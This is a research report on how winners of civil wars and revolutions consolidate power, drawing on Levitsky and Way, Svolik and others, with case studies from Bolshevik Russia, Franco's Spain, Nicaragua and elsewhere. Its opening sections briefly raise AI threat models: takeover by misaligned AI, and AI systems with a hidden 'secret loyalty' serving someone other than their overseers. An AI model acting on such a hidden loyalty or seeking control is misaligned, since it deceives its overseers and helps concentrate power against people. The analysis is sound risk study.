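# How the winner of a conflict consolidates power, and what advanced AI could change

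## What it means to win a conflict and then consolidate power

Consolidation of power is the process by which the winner of an armed or political conflict turns victory into control that no rival inside the country can soon overturn. The Bolsheviks managed it in Russia after 1917, the Communists in China after 1949, Fidel Castro's movement in Cuba after 1959. Many other winners failed, and a few did not try. Historians and political scientists know the process from the civil wars, revolutions and dictatorships of the past century or so. Lately people who study the risks of artificial intelligence have taken it up as well. 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, argues that a small group in command of advanced AI systems could seize power and then use those systems to secure its rule, perhaps for a very long time. (80,000 Hours is an organisation that advises people on which problems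 to spend their careers on.)

### Winning, taking office, consolidating, entrenching

The fall of a capital may not bring a movement to power, although news reports tend to treat it as the moment that does. Uzonyi (2025) points out in *Capitals Under Siege* that many rebels have reached the capital and then lost the war.

A faction has won when the conflict ends and it has the strongest armed force in the country. The winner can be a government that has beaten its rebels. Scholars disagree about what counts as a rebel victory, so the estimates of how often rebels win that Wedgwood Young and Florea (2025) collect in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war* range from about a tenth of civil wars to as much as a third.

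Seizing office means taking the formal posts, such as the presidency and the ministries, and it can come well after the victory. In Liberia, Charles Taylor's rebel movement fought from 1989 to 1996 and emerged as the most powerful faction, but Taylor became president only in 1997, when he won an election in a landslide. Drawing partly on interviews in Monrovia, Thaler's *How Do Rebels Rule When They Win?* attributes the landslide to his movement's strength and to voters' expectation that he would go back to war if he lost. Taylor did not consolidate power after taking office, and a new civil war began in 1999 and he was out of office by 2003.

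Entrenching power is harder than consolidating it. A ruler or party is entrenched when its institutions and forces can maintain its control through crises, failures and changes of leader. Francisco Franco won the Spanish Civil War in 1939, and no rival inside Spain came close to removing him before he died in 1975. Yet within little more than three years of his death, the king he had picked as his successor had overseen free elections and a democratic constitution. Franco had consolidated power, but his regime did not outlive him. Communist rule in the Soviet Union, by contrast, survived the crisis of June 1941, which Levitsky and Way describe in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*. Stalin had ignored warnings of the German invasion, whole divisions had lost touch with their commanders, and when members of the Politburo came to his country house uninvited, he seems to have expected them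 to arrest him. They did not, and Communist rule lasted another half century.

The winner may be one person or a group that acts as one. Thaler's cases range from collective leadership to control by one man. The Sandinistas, who took power in Nicaragua in 1979, had a collective leadership with a shared ideology. Yoweri Museveni's movement in Uganda had collective bodies, but he plainly dominated them. Taylor pushed aside or killed his potential rivals until he controlled his movement. This report treats a group as a single actor if it meets Levitsky and Way's test for cohesion, which is that senior figures almost never defect to the opposition, even in a crisis. Senior figures in a cohesive group may still quarrel, and sometimes kill each other.

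The winner needs, first of all, to control state security, meaning the army, the police and the intelligence services. He also needs to control information, both what the public can learn and what reaches him, and the population's ability to organise against him. The last days of Nicolae Ceauşescu in Romania show how quickly a ruler can lose control of all three. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, recounts how in December 1989, after riots in the town of Timişoara, the government called a rally in Bucharest for Ceauşescu to condemn them. He had misjudged the crowd of about 100,000, which turned on him. Protest spread across the country, and the army stopped shooting. Within three days the new authorities had arrested him, and after a summary trial soldiers executed him.

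### Four sources of danger

A new ruler can lose power to his allies, his armed forces, the population, or foreign states and the armed exiles they support.

A ruler's allies are dangerous to him because he needs them. Nobody controls enough soldiers, officials and money to rule alone, so he bargains with party leaders, generals or old comrades. Svolik argues that dictatorship differs from other politics because no independent authority can enforce agreements among the powerful, and violence is always available as a last resort. If the ruler cheats an ally, the ally's only remedy is to help replace him. While that threat is credible, the regime has power-sharing, in which allies hold posts or forces that let them resist. If the ruler repeatedly takes a little more power and gets away with it, the threat fades and power-sharing gives way to personal rule.

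Soldiers pose a related problem, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had ousted his predecessor in 1987, kept his army small and badly equipped for this reason. A ruler who faces a large armed opposition can't do the same, because he needs a strong army and has to accept the leverage it gives his officers.

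Regime insiders have removed far more dictators than the population has. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process, and could establish what happened to 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16. Svolik's insiders include civilian colleagues as well as officers, so the figures do not separate allies from armed forces. They also count every leader who fell, whether or not the regime fell too. Communist rule continued, for example, after Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

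Foreign enemies are probably a greater danger to the winner of a revolution than the figure of 16 cases out of 303 suggests. Levitsky and Way identify twenty regimes since 1900 that came out of violent social revolution, and seventeen of those revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Outsiders or their clients defeated and destroyed four of the regimes early, in Finland, Hungary, Cambodia and Afghanistan, while the regimes' own soldiers overthrew only two. Twenty is a small number, and these governments had alarmed their neighbours by setting out to overturn a social order, but outsiders seem to rank higher among the dangers they faced than among those facing dictators in general. Foreign support can also bring armed opponents back from near defeat. Syrian rebels drove out Bashar al-Asad in December 2024, and Thaler, speaking to UC Santa Barbara's news service, named Turkey's role there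 as an example of the sponsorship that makes rebel victory more likely.

### What the subject leaves out

A military coup can install a dictator as firmly as a civil war can, but the plotters start inside the state. They already have commands, and their army survives the takeover. Levitsky and Way therefore exclude coups from their count, along with "revolutions from above" such as Gamal Abdel Nasser's in Egypt. For the winner of a conflict, a coup is mainly a threat. Svolik uses the word "coup" more broadly than most people do, for any forced removal of an authoritarian leader by insiders, with or without soldiers.

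Some elected leaders dismantle the checks on their power, a process that political scientists call democratic backsliding. These leaders start with a legal title to office and no defeated enemy, and their opponents keep parties, newspapers and seats in parliament during the process. 80,000 Hours notes that backsliding ends in outright dictatorship in rare cases.

The debate about AI adds two further possibilities. In a takeover by misaligned AI, systems with goals that nobody intended would gain control for themselves, and no human faction would have won. In the other case, a human ruler pursues human aims with an AI workforce, meaning many AI systems under one command that do the work of soldiers, officials, analysts or researchers. 80,000 Hours treats these as separate problems but notes that some of the same dynamics could lead to either. The two are harder to tell apart if an AI system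 has a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it is supposed to serve. If it secretly serves a person, that person gains the power, so it makes sense to class the event as a human seizure of power.

People could also lose their influence without any conflict. Governments now have selfish reasons to keep their citizens healthy and content, since citizens work, pay taxes and can rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that this incentive would weaken, even where elections continued, if AI companies came to supply most of the government's revenue. This process is slow and need not have a victor, but it could make a later victor's task easier. 80,000 Hours also says that a group which seized one institution, even a powerful government, might still be far from making all the important decisions about the future, much as someone who takes office may not yet have consolidated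 power.

### Three hard cases

José Figueres won Costa Rica's civil war in the spring of 1948. He had taken up arms after the legislature annulled a presidential election that the opposition candidate, Otilio Ulate, appeared to have won. After about six weeks of fighting, Figueres led a junta that ruled by decree. In December 1948 he abolished the army, and in November 1949 the junta handed the presidency to Ulate.

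Figueres governed actively between winning and leaving office. His junta nationalised the banks and banned the communist party. It also faced the usual dangers. Exiles from the losing side invaded from Nicaragua within days of the army's abolition, and the following April his own security minister attempted a coup. Abolishing the army may have been partly self-interested, since it left fewer officers to plot against him, but it also gave up the main instrument of lasting control, and Figueres then gave up office. He won and governed without consolidating power, so consolidation must be something a winner does rather than an automatic result of victory.

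Nicaragua is a less clear case. The Sandinistas destroyed the old regime's National Guard, built their own army and faced no coup from it despite a severe economic crisis. In February 1990 they held an election, lost it to Violeta Chamorro, and left office. They seem to have been consolidated through most of the 1980s, in the sense that no rival inside the country could have beaten them by force without outside help. They were not entrenched, because their hold on government did not survive war and economic collapse. Thaler blames the United States, which imposed an economic blockade and sponsored the Contra rebels. Levitsky and Way discuss Nicaragua with Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau in a chapter on accommodation, their term for revolutionaries who temper their programme to avoid a violent reaction. They also note that the Catholic Church kept its ability to mobilise people against the government.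 These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say how much weight each deserves.

The Sandinistas kept some power after losing the presidency in 1990. Humberto Ortega, brother of the defeated president Daniel Ortega, remained head of the army until 1995, so a party can hand over the presidency and still keep much of its control over state security. Daniel Ortega regained the presidency in the 2006 election and has since built his rule through backsliding, a different route from the one he took in 1979.

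The Nazis consolidated power in Germany without having won a war. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933, in a cabinet where conservatives outnumbered Nazis. By July the Nazis were the only legal party. Levitsky and Way do not count the regime as revolutionary because the Nazis came to power through institutions, with the backing of state officials, and the German state never collapsed. Excluding it seems right for this report too, because the case is poor evidence about what victory contributes to consolidation, though Hitler's actions after January 1933 are still good evidence about consolidation itself. He had inherited an army that was not his own. In June 1934 he had the leaders of his party militia murdered, partly to satisfy the army's generals, and ten years later a group of army officers tried to kill him.

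### What a victor starts with

Stalin faced no such attempt from his officers, although he had purged about 90 per cent of the top military command in 1937 and 1938. One pair of cases proves little, but Levitsky and Way offer a reason to think the difference has to do with origins. A revolution usually breaks up the old army. Soldiers mutiny or desert or, if they served a colonial power, go home. The winners then dismantle what is left and build new forces around their own fighters, which lets them place party officials at every level from the start. Kwame Nkrumah tried to do this in Ghana with an army he had not created, and the officers resisted and overthrew him in 1966.

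Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, reach a similar result in a different way for Africa between 1960 and 2017. Regimes founded by rebels had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes there. Meng and Paine argue that a rebel leader in a long war has to delegate real authority to his commanders to win battles, and that their years of dealing with one another make later promises to share power believable. Such regimes more often appointed a defence minister, typically a senior veteran of the rebellion, while other rulers were warier of giving anyone the job.

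A victor who is new to power can still be weak on the day he wins. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the main cities, and Enver Hoxha declared victory in Albania in 1944 with barely any state to run. The political scientist George Pettee compared victorious revolutionaries to "fearful children, exploring an empty house, not sure that it is empty." A government that wins a civil war already has an army and a state, but it also keeps its old officers and whatever ambitions they have.

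Some rebel victors do not really have an army of their own either. Wedgwood Young and Florea classify rebel victories by how much threat the defeated regime still poses, how much the victory depended on outsiders, and how divided the rebels are. They illustrate the differences with the Central African Republic, where François Bozizé took power by rebellion in 2003. Séléka, a coalition of rebel groups, began an offensive against him in December 2012 and captured the capital three months later. Its leader, Michel Djotodia, declared the coalition dissolved in September 2013, could not make its fighters obey him, and resigned in January 2014.

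## How long the regimes of victorious movements last

Djotodia left office ten months after his fighters took the capital, while the Communists who won China's civil war in 1949 are still in power. To explain such differences, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) compared the lifespans of authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015 in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, a book developed from that project, Levitsky and Way (2022) argue that dictatorships that emerge from violent social revolutions last far longer than others, mainly because of the wars these revolutions provoke.

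### Twenty regimes

Levitsky and Way define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, with mass mobilisation and a collapse of the state, that sets off rapid change in both the state and the social order. The definition excludes coups and many rebel victories because it requires the new government to attack powerful interests or a whole way of life, for example by redistributing land, abolishing a social class or trying to spread revolution abroad. Museveni's movement in Uganda fought its way to power but attempted none of this, so they call it a political revolution and leave it off their list. Their findings cover only social revolutions and may not hold for other victors.

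The researchers started from a list of 355 autocracies that other political scientists had compiled. They excluded governments that came to power by election, succession or coup, and then those that made no attempt to remake society, which left eighteen revolutionary governments. The list omits regimes that fell before the first January after they took power, which would make revolutionary governments look more durable than they were if many had fallen within months. To check for this, the researchers also went through 219 autocratic leaders who had held office for at least a day but less than a year, and found two more revolutionary governments, in Finland and Hungary.

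| Fate | Regimes |
|---|---|
| Fell within about five years | Finland (1918), Hungary (1919), Cambodia (1975–79), Afghanistan (1996–2001) |
| Fell after 11 to 25 years | Nicaragua (1979–90), Bolivia (1952–64), Guinea-Bissau (1974–99) |
| Fell after 45 years or more | Yugoslavia (1945–90), Albania (1944–91), Russia (1917–91), Mexico (1915–2000) |
| In power in 2022 | China (1949), Vietnam (1954), Cuba (1959), Algeria (1962), Angola (1975), Mozambique (1975), Iran (1979), Eritrea (1993), Rwanda (1994) |

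All nine regimes in the last row were still governing at the end of 2025. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran that June, and Cuba was in its worst economic crisis since the 1990s, so those two are the most likely of the nine to have lost power by late 2026. The Taliban have governed Afghanistan again since August 2021, but the table covers only their first period in power.

### Reading the survival figures

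A survival curve shows the share of regimes expected to reach each age. It starts at 100 per cent and steps down at each age when a regime fell. A regime still standing when the data end counts for the years it has lasted and then leaves the calculation, so the estimate doesn't require guessing when it will fall.

Levitsky and Way estimate that 71 per cent of revolutionary regimes survive for thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of other autocracies. In any given year, revolutionary regimes are about a fifth as likely to break down. *Revolutions and lasting change* (The World, 2020) gives an average lifespan of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for other autocracies.

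The 71 per cent figure excludes Finland and Hungary. Of the other eighteen regimes, four fell within twelve years and fourteen survived. Two of those fourteen, Eritrea and Rwanda, are left out of the next step because they were only just over twenty years old when the data ended in 2015. Of the remaining twelve, Guinea-Bissau's regime fell after 25 years, which gives 14/18 × 11/12, or 71 per cent. Including Finland and Hungary lowers the figure to 14/20 × 11/12, or 64 per cent, which is still more than three times the figure for other autocracies.

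Lachapelle and colleagues found that revolutionary regimes broke down at about a quarter of the rate of the rest, even after controlling for wealth, economic growth, population and oil. Most revolutionary regimes also have strong ruling parties, and party-based dictatorships tend to last longer whatever their origin. But even among party-based regimes, the revolutionary ones were less than half as likely as the others to collapse in a given year.

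There are so few cases that a handful of long-lived regimes could account for the whole result. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this by removing Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria from the data, one after another. With all six removed, the remaining revolutionary regimes still broke down at less than half the rate of other autocracies. But when the model also controlled for regime type, the effect was no longer statistically significant once the first four were removed. This is a severe test because it discards the best evidence for the theory, and adjusting for strong parties may be unfair if revolutions help to create them. Still, the result leaves real doubt about how much a revolutionary origin adds to the advantage of having a strong party.

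Hindsight could also have biased the list, because whoever decides what counts as a social revolution already knows which regimes lasted. The list holds up fairly well on this point. Levitsky and Way include two cases they describe as borderline, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, and both regimes fell within thirty years. Leaving them out would have raised the figure from 71 per cent to 81, so including them weakened the evidence for the theory.

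### From radical measures to war

Most of these governments started weak. Castro ruled without a party until 1965, and Mexico's revolutionaries went more than a decade without one. A weak new government would normally seek allies. Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, for example, tried to bring nationalists, Marxists and religious conservatives into one coalition. The Bolsheviks instead abolished private property and repudiated Russia's foreign debts, and Castro's government tried to export armed revolution across Latin America against the advice of its Soviet patrons. Levitsky and Way doubt that a leader who cared only about keeping power would take such risks. They attribute these choices to ideology, which convinced the leaders that they would eventually win.

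According to the theory, the radical measures provoke a counter-revolutionary war or the threat of one. If the regime survives, the danger leaves it with three "pillars": a cohesive elite, a strong and loyal coercive apparatus (the army, police and intelligence services), and a society in which the regime has destroyed rival organisations.

War followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions, but that doesn't show that radical measures caused it. In China, Vietnam and Yugoslavia, much of the fighting came before the movement took national power. Levitsky and Way reasonably describe these cases as the same sequence in a different order, but the different order means that the war was not always a reaction to what the new government did.

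Revolutionaries who held back provide better evidence. Guerrilla movements with Soviet-bloc support took power in Guinea-Bissau, Angola and Mozambique after Portuguese rule ended in the mid-1970s. The movement in Guinea-Bissau was in a stronger military position than the other two, but its first president, Luís Cabral, was more moderate, and his government scaled back its programme to avoid conflict. The regime never faced a war on the scale of those in Angola and Mozambique, but it faced repeated coup attempts, and a military rebellion brought it down in 1999. The regimes in Angola and Mozambique fought long civil wars against foreign-backed insurgents and outlived the one in Guinea-Bissau. Angola's oil makes the comparison imperfect, but it is about as close to a controlled test as this subject offers.

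Bolivia's revolutionaries depended on the United States, because no rival superpower was there to support them. They dropped radical measures when these became inconvenient, left the trade unions able to mobilise against them, and fell to a coup after twelve years.

Regimes that chose accommodation lasted longer than the word "unstable" suggests, however. Twelve years is not far below the average for non-revolutionary autocracies, and Guinea-Bissau's twenty-five is well above it. Algeria's rulers also compromised, and their regime has survived palace coups and a civil war. All four regimes that collapsed early had taken the radical course. Levitsky and Way acknowledge that concessions help a revolutionary government through its first years but do little to protect it from later coups and splits.

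### Does war strengthen a regime or only test it?

The Hungarian Soviet Republic lasted from March to July 1919, when Romanian troops with Allied backing destroyed it. The Khmer Rouge provoked a war with Vietnam and lost. The Taliban refused to break with al-Qaeda after the September 2001 attacks, and an American intervention removed them. Levitsky and Way suggest that radicalism is most often fatal in small, exposed states, though they admit that four cases are too few to generalise from. Cuba's regime survived, with Soviet help, although the country is small and close to the United States. The theory explains why radical regimes tend to die early or last for decades, but it is not much use for predicting which will happen.

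Another objection is that war eliminates weak regimes rather than strengthening the survivors, which may have been tougher from the start. This seems partly right for China and Vietnam, where the Communists had built parties and armies before they took power. It fits Cuba less well, because Castro began with about 5,000 badly organised soldiers and his government built a force of 300,000 under the threat of invasion.

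Some earlier condition might also cause both the revolution and the regime's long life. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions usually result from weak states, defeat in war and rulers who have hollowed out their own institutions, which should make the next regime less stable. This is a good answer about conditions in the country, but it does not address the movement itself. An unusually disciplined organisation would be more likely both to win and to last.

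### The three pillars

Levitsky and Way measure cohesion by how rarely senior figures defect. Vietnam's party leadership had no defections during the whole war against the United States, and Cuba's had none in the economic collapse that followed the end of Soviet aid. In Zambia, whose ruling party did not come out of a revolution, an economic crisis and protests in 1991 set off a wave of defections. One defector explained that "only a stupid fly" follows a dead body to the grave. The measure has a flaw, because observers can see whether officials stay loyal in a crisis only once the crisis has come, and by then they usually know whether the regime survived it. Cohesion measured this way partly describes durability, so it can't fully explain why some regimes last.

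The evidence on army loyalty is more independent. Lachapelle and colleagues found that revolutionary regimes were a little over half as likely as other autocracies to face a coup attempt in a given year, after controlling for wealth, growth, population and oil.

Their evidence on the size of armies is much weaker. For each of six countries, they built a statistical double, a weighted blend of other countries chosen to resemble the real one before its revolution, and compared the two armies afterwards. Only Cuba and Rwanda ended up with larger armies than their doubles. In Cambodia, China, Iran and Nicaragua, the army was on average the same size as the double's or slightly smaller. The doubles for Cambodia and China were a poor match even before the revolution, and army size doesn't measure police or informers. But if revolutionary wars regularly produced outsized armies, more than two of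 the six countries should have had one.

Levitsky and Way distinguish regimes that destroyed or tamed all rival organisations from regimes that left at least one able to mobilise people. Bolivia's unions and Algeria's network of mosques survived, and both regimes later faced serious unrest. In the Soviet Union, Cuba and Vietnam, opposition movements found it extremely hard to get established.

Dimitrov (2023), a political scientist at Tulane University, points out in his review of *Revolution and Dictatorship* that only six of the twenty regimes have all three pillars: the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba, Albania and Angola. He is doubtful about Angola, because the party that supposedly lost its power to organise there holds more than 40 per cent of the seats in parliament. Mexico's and Iran's regimes lasted for decades without all three pillars, and Algeria's reached sixty years with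 only one. The pillars may well help a regime last, but it can evidently manage without some of them.

Dimitrov also notes that five of the six were plainly communist. Levitsky and Way exclude thirteen regimes as foreign-controlled, among them North Korea and most of communist Eastern Europe. He thinks most of the thirteen also developed all three pillars, including several that had no revolution, so communist rule may explain some of the durability that the theory attributes to revolution. Lachapelle and colleagues had adjusted for communist rule, and the effect of revolution remained. The events of 1989 also count against Dimitrov's suggestion, because the Eastern European regimes collapsed within months of one another once Moscow stopped supporting them, while those in China, Cuba and Vietnam survived. North Korea supports his suggestion, because it began under Soviet control and has outlived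 the Soviet Union by more than thirty years.

### How the advantage wears off

The pillars decay at different speeds. Levitsky and Way think that elite cohesion weakens first, as the threat recedes and the founders die. The party then has to rely on ambition and patronage to hold together, which makes it more dependent on economic growth. The willingness to shoot demonstrators also fades. Officers who fought in the revolution have experience of violence and the respect of their men, and their successors may have neither. In the Soviet Union, violent repression of protests declined sharply from the mid-1960s, and by the late 1980s the leadership had trouble getting the armed services to act against crowds.

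Routine surveillance and party control over the army last much longer. China's capacity for surveillance has grown since the revolutionary generation left power. Independent organisations can also take decades to recover. In Mexico, the opposition was still weak in the 1990s, some eighty years after the revolution.

### Civil wars that end in peace or democracy

Research on how civil wars end is mostly about whether peace lasts, rather than whether the winner's regime does. Toft (2010), in *Ending Civil Wars*, examined civil wars from 1940 to 2002 and found that they were more likely to restart after a negotiated settlement than after one side won. Peace held better after rebel victories in particular than after settlements. One likely reason is that a victor can rebuild the army and police under a single command, while a settlement often leaves both sides armed. There are exceptions, such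 as Liberia, where Charles Taylor's victory was followed by only about two years of peace.

*Rethinking Rebellions*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, argues that rebel victories also lead to more democracy, and that settlements do no better in this respect than other endings. This seems hard to reconcile with Levitsky and Way, whose twenty regimes all began as dictatorships. Part of the explanation is that many of Toft's rebel victories were not social revolutions. Uganda, her main example, is one of these, but it is an awkward example of democracy because Museveni had been president for 24 years when she published.

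Reyko Huang argues in *The Wartime Origins of Democratization* (2016) that rebels who depend on ordinary people for food, money and recruits have to draw them into politics, and that those people are then more likely to demand a say after the war. In her account, rebels who live off minerals or foreign sponsors create no such pressure. Nepal's Maoists, who relied heavily on villagers, made peace in 2006, won the most seats in the 2008 election and accepted defeat in the next one. However, they had not won the war outright, and other parties were strong enough to compete with them. The Communists in China and Vietnam had also depended on peasants, but after winning they left them no independent organisation through which to make demands.

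## Taking over institutions and removing rival organisations

Victors target organisations as well as individuals, because one person can do little to a government alone. Opponents are more dangerous when they expect others to act with them, and organisations create that expectation. A party can replace a leader whom the police have arrested. A union can call every railway worker out on strike on the same morning. Churches have buildings, money and a weekly audience, newspapers reach thousands of people at once, and landowners can pay for armed men. Judges rarely lead revolts, but if they rule an order illegal, officials have a reason to disobey it together.

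In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way note that unions, religious institutions and civic associations helped to undermine dictatorships in Poland, Brazil, the Philippines and South Korea. They add that criminal gangs and local fiefdoms had sheltered the Chinese Communists before 1949. The new Communist government eliminated these gangs and fiefdoms, which denied its own opponents the same shelter. Protest can still break out without such organisations, as it has in China and Iran, but it is harder to sustain.

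### Abolishing, capturing and duplicating

A winner can abolish an institution, capture it or build a parallel one. Abolition is quick and leaves opponents nothing to retake, but the winner loses the work the institution did, and its former staff are left unemployed and aggrieved.

Capture means keeping the institution and changing who controls it. The winner gets trained staff, but he has to watch people who may only be pretending to obey, and some will refuse openly. In late 1917 the Bolsheviks appointed a commissar to oversee the commission that was running Russia's national election. Its members would not work with him, so the new government dismissed them in Sovnarkom's *Decree on Dismissal of the Electoral Commission* (1917). (Sovnarkom is the Russian abbreviation for the Council of People's Commissars, the cabinet that Lenin chaired.)

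A parallel institution does the same job as an existing one but takes orders only from the winner. With one in place, he doesn't have to trust the old staff, but he has to pay for two institutions, and the people running the new one may develop ambitions of their own.

### Russia, 1917 to 1922

The Bolsheviks took power in Petrograd on 7 November 1917 (25 October in the calendar Russia then used) in the name of the soviets, elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants in which several socialist parties had seats. Two days later, the Council of People's Commissars' *Decree on the Press* (1917) gave the government power to close any publication that called for resistance, spread sedition through slander or incited crime. Lenin signed the decree, which called the bourgeois press "no less dangerous than bombs and machine-guns". It also promised complete press freedom, under a broad and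 progressive law, once the new order was secure, but his government never passed that law.

Some Bolsheviks objected at once. On 17 November Yuri Larin asked the Central Executive Committee, the soviets' standing parliament, to revoke the decree. He wanted to leave all political repression to a special tribunal, with seats allotted in proportion to each party's strength. He lost by 31 votes to 22, according to the committee's *Bolshevik Debates on Censorship* (1917). Trotsky defended the closures as a measure for the duration of the civil war. Lenin suggested sharing out presses and paper according to the votes each party won, but this was never done. It would soon have given the largest share to the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), a party supported mainly by peasants. Three days after the vote, Sovnarkom's *Decree Proclaiming Advertising a State Monopoly* (1917) restricted paid advertisements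 to government and soviet publications, which threatened the income of every independent newspaper.

Four commissars resigned during the same session because they wanted a government of all the parties in the soviets. They warned that a purely Bolshevik government could stay in power only by terror. The railway union had threatened to strike for a similar coalition. Lenin brought only one other party into the government that December, the Left SRs, who had broken with the rest of their party. They left in March 1918 over the peace treaty with Germany and rebelled against the Bolsheviks in July.

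The Cadets, Russia's main liberal party, had few votes but had ties to rebellious generals. On 11 December the government ordered the arrest of everyone on the party's leading bodies, without naming individuals (Council of People's Commissars, *Arrest of Counter-Revolutionary Cadets*, 1917).

Civil servants differed from other rivals because the government needed their work. The editorial notes to Lenin's draft decree on sabotage (1917) report that a strike by senior officials seemed possible. Latsis (1921), in *Why the Cheka was Created*, also listed risings by army officers and the railwaymen's planned strike. Latsis was an official of the Cheka, the first Soviet secret police, which the government founded on 20 December under Feliks Dzerzhinsky. Its founding text, the Soviet of People's Commissars' *Establishment of the Cheka* (1917), directed it to watch the press, saboteurs, strikers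 and the Right SRs. It could confiscate property, confine people and take away their food cards. It was supposed to do only preliminary investigations and leave trials to a revolutionary tribunal, but within months its men were shooting prisoners without trial.

The Cheka was a parallel institution, and the cabinet appointed its members, as the Central Executive Committee's *All-Russian Cheka Created* (1918) confirmed. *What's the context* (2017), by historians at the British government, notes that the Cheka used the tsarist secret police's methods and some of its staff. Larin's tribunal had been the obvious alternative, but it would have given other parties a say over arrests.

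Voting for the Constituent Assembly, which was to decide how Russia would be governed, had begun on 25 November. Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly* gives the SR factions about half of the 42 million votes and the Bolsheviks 24 per cent. The Presidential Library's *Elections to the Constituent Assembly began* puts the SRs at between 39.5 and 45.5 per cent, so they may have needed allies for a majority. Siegelbaum thinks Lenin gained time by letting the election go ahead, because many opponents took his government for another temporary one. Lenin then complained that voters had been unable to choose between Left and Right SRs. The complaint was fair, because the party had drawn up its lists before it split, but a new election would have solved the problem.

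The Assembly met once, on 18 January 1918. Its members elected the Right SR Viktor Chernov as president and passed a land law before the soldiers around the building told them to adjourn. The next day Red Guards kept them out. The Central Executive Committee's *Dissolution of the Constituent Assembly* (1918) justified this by calling the soviets the true representatives of the working classes. Abolishing the Assembly was much easier because the soviets already existed as a parallel institution. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* records that the government even proposed giving the Bolshevik and Left SR deputies seats in the soviets' own parliament. The SRs, who had led the elected Assembly, tried to revive it on the Volga but attracted little support, and the White leader Alexander Kolchak overthrew what remained of it in November 1918.

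Levitsky and Way argue that the civil war gave the Bolsheviks the excuse and the means to wipe out the other socialist parties, and finished off the landowning class. The Bolsheviks expelled the Mensheviks and the SRs from the soviets' parliament in June 1918, but readmitted some of them when the Whites were advancing, then arrested many of their leaders in 1921. A socialist coalition against the Whites was therefore possible for a time, though the Bolsheviks could end it when they chose.

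By then former supporters were challenging the Bolsheviks. In the winter of 1921, sailors at Kronstadt, the naval base outside Petrograd, rebelled in the name of the soviets. The Kronstadt insurgents (1921) demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot, an end to the Communists' special political departments, and free speech for workers, peasants, anarchists and left socialists. They did not ask for the Constituent Assembly to be restored. Von Geldern's *Kronstadt Uprising* describes how the government isolated the island, blacked out news of the revolt and sent meat, shoes and clothing to Petrograd. About 45,000 troops took part in the final assault, and the revolt was over by 18 March. The government gave way on the economy, replacing the seizure of grain with a tax, but made no political concessions.

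While the troops were attacking, the Communist Party was holding its Tenth Congress in Moscow. The congress's resolution *On Party Unity* (1921) ordered every group within the party that had its own platform to dissolve immediately, on pain of expulsion. It allowed a special meeting of senior officials to expel even a member of the Central Committee, the party's governing body, by a two-thirds vote. One delegate proposed an amendment saying that members should discuss disputed points at general meetings and in the press. The congress rejected it, according to the editors of Lenin's papers from the congress (1921). Stalin later used the ban against his rivals.

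The Tenth Party Congress broke up the Workers' Opposition, which wanted the trade unions to run industry. The Bolsheviks preferred to keep the unions and change their purpose. In *Lenin on the Trade Union Controversy at the Tenth Party Congress* (1921), Lenin cited a January 1918 resolution that had shifted the unions' main work to economic organisation.

The Orthodox Church was the largest independent organisation left. In 1922 the government seized church valuables, officially for famine relief, tried clergy who resisted, and backed a breakaway "Living Church". With state support, the new church took over many parishes, but most believers stayed loyal to the patriarch, who headed the old church. That summer the government also put leading Socialist Revolutionaries on trial.

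War is a reasonable explanation for why the Bolsheviks closed newspapers in 1917, but it cannot explain why they went on removing rivals after they had won. Lenin defended the early measures by saying that the civil war had already started, and in November 1917 Cossack troops had just marched on Petrograd. But the last big White army in European Russia left Crimea in November 1920, before the ban on factions, the mass arrests of Mensheviks and the trial of the SRs.

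### Spain after 1939

Franco started with an army, and in 1937 he merged the parties that supported him into one. His Law of Political Responsibilities, issued in February 1939, outlawed the parties and unions of the defeated side and confiscated their property. It also made individuals liable for political acts as far back as October 1934 and for "grave passivity" during the war. Courts could fine people, bar them from their professions or banish them from their home towns. If someone died, their heirs could be held liable for the fine.

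The law was too broad for the courts to apply. By late 1941 they had opened more than 100,000 cases and decided fewer than half. The government narrowed the law in 1942 and closed the special courts in 1945.

Franco took over the schools and ministries. State schoolteachers had to apply for their own jobs, and commissions investigated their politics, religion and private lives. The commissions punished roughly a quarter of primary teachers, transferring some and dismissing others. A law of August 1939 reserved 80 per cent of vacancies in many public posts for groups such as veterans of Franco's army, former prisoners of the Republic and relatives of the dead. The purge therefore also created jobs for supporters, though children lost experienced teachers.

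Franco replaced the unions with state syndicates that workers and employers both had to join. In the 1960s, Communists and other activists won shop-floor elections inside these syndicates and used the posts to organise strikes. Franco had left the Catholic Church largely independent because it was an ally, and by the 1960s some priests were letting illegal labour groups meet in their churches. The Bolsheviks had treated the Orthodox Church as an enemy and left their opponents no such refuge.

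### Armies that became parties

Rebels who win a long war may already have the beginnings of a ruling party. *The Importance of Winning* (2016), by the political scientist Terrence Lyons, examines how insurgents in Uganda, Ethiopia and Rwanda turned their armies into authoritarian parties. Lyons attributes the strength of these parties to habits and structures left over from a long civil war, and to the demands of governing straight after victory. The Ugandan and Ethiopian movements built strong parties without a social revolution in Levitsky and Way's sense.

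In Uganda, Museveni's guerrillas organised village councils in the areas they held, then extended the councils across the country after taking the capital in 1986. His government never formally abolished the older parties, but for nearly twenty years it barred them from campaigning for office as parties, which gave him much of the same benefit.

Rwanda's victors took power in 1994 and at first governed in coalition with other parties. In 2003, shortly before the first presidential election since the genocide, parliament voted to ban the Democratic Republican Movement, their most important coalition partner.

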